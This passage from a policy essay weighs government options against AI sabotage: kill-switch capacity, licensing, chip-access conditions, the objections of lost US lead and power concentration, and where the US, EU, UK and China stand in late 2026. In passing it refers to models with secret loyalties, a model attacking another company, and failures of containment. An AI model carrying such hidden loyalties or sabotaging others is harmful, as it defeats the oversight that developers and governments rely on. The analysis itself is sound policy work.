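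Under some proposals, governments would build the means to restrict or slow AI before deciding to use them. In its research agenda, MIRI calls the technical and legal means of restricting dangerous AI an "Off Switch", which countries could build first and use later for a halt. According to a report by IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

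Incidents can create political will more quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready.

Public incidents are an unreliable source of political will to prevent sabotage, because a successful secret loyalty may cause none for years, whereas a model that attacks another company causes one. The incidents politicians see are mostly failures of containment, so they tend to respond with shutdown powers rather than requirements to keep records of training data. Public test attacks on developers' data pipelines might create political will more effectively, because they would show the weakness before it causes real damage.

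Cheap techniques can also reduce political will, because a government that already requires hashes may feel it has dealt with sabotage. Advocates of cheap checks should say plainly what those checks miss.

### The case against strictness

Critics can reasonably object that the United States would lose its lead under strict rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Rules that slowed American development by 10% would shrink that lead by 1.2 months a year and eliminate it in five years, while a 50% slowdown would eliminate it in one year.

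One reply is that many checks add expense rather than delay, since a separate cluster can replay segments while training continues. Strict security also protects the lead by making theft harder. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. These replies are fairly convincing for a 10% delay but much less so for isolation that halves the speed of research.

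Strictness could also concentrate power. Perhaps only the richest companies could afford a licence, and the state would gain a great deal of control over them. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that politicians who took AI this seriously might take over the companies. Comparing models from independent developers would then be of very little use, because one government would control them all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is riskier.

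Publishing the research and dividing powers between institutions would reduce this danger. The danger is still a serious objection, especially to a regime meant to prevent sabotage, because the regime could strengthen the most capable potential saboteur. A country whose courts and legislature can't restrain its intelligence services might be better off with weaker licensing and several independent companies.

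Development could also move abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. A company that refused oversight couldn't get enough chips to train a frontier model, and a country without certified regulation couldn't import them. This might work because many steps in chip production have only one to three suppliers. It would work less well as China makes more of its own chips, or if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

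Even a successful agreement may not last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that Russia and the United States maintained nuclear arms treaties for decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal collapsed much sooner. The post also estimates that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves some for a secret project. Regulators shouldn't assume they will have ten years, so they should start with the work that can't wait, such as preserving current models and their training records.

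*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that critics should compare international coordination with what would happen by default, rather than with an optimistic alternative in which the United States uses its whole lead for safety work. The downsides of regulating against sabotage should be judged the same way. By default, companies decide for themselves how much to check their models, under security that outsiders put at roughly Level 2 or 3. In a country with working courts, licensing with limited delay looks better than this default. The case for full isolation is weaker until someone measures how much it slows research.

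### Where governments stand

No major government had reached the level of national licensing by December 2026. The United States was between voluntary commitments and disclosure laws, because its binding rules came mostly from states such as California.

American policy has also weakened at least once. Belfield describes a federal rule, in force in 2024, that required companies to tell the government how they protected the integrity of the training process. It came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Inspectors may need records ten years after they are made, and an executive order is a poor basis for keeping them because a later president can revoke it.

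The European Union went further than disclosure laws but stopped short of licensing. Its authorities can withdraw a model, but developers don't need permission to train one.

Britain was still at the voluntary level, though the parliamentary committee's proposals would take it close to licensing if the government adopted them.

China's political will is harder to judge. In 2024, Belfield listed it among the governments that had made frontier AI regulation official policy, and noted that a draft Chinese law used a computing threshold. That suggests more legal control than in Britain, but it isn't evidence that anyone checks Chinese models for sabotage. The state's influence over its companies could make checks easier to impose but also easier to corrupt. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might welcome an agreement because it is behind in the AI race.

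The two rivals have a dialogue but no agreement on verification. IFP recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures, which seems realistic. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't yet exist, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like its Plan A at 5% to 20%. Joint tests of monitoring equipment would require much less trust than either agreement, and could start in a data centre that holds no secrets.
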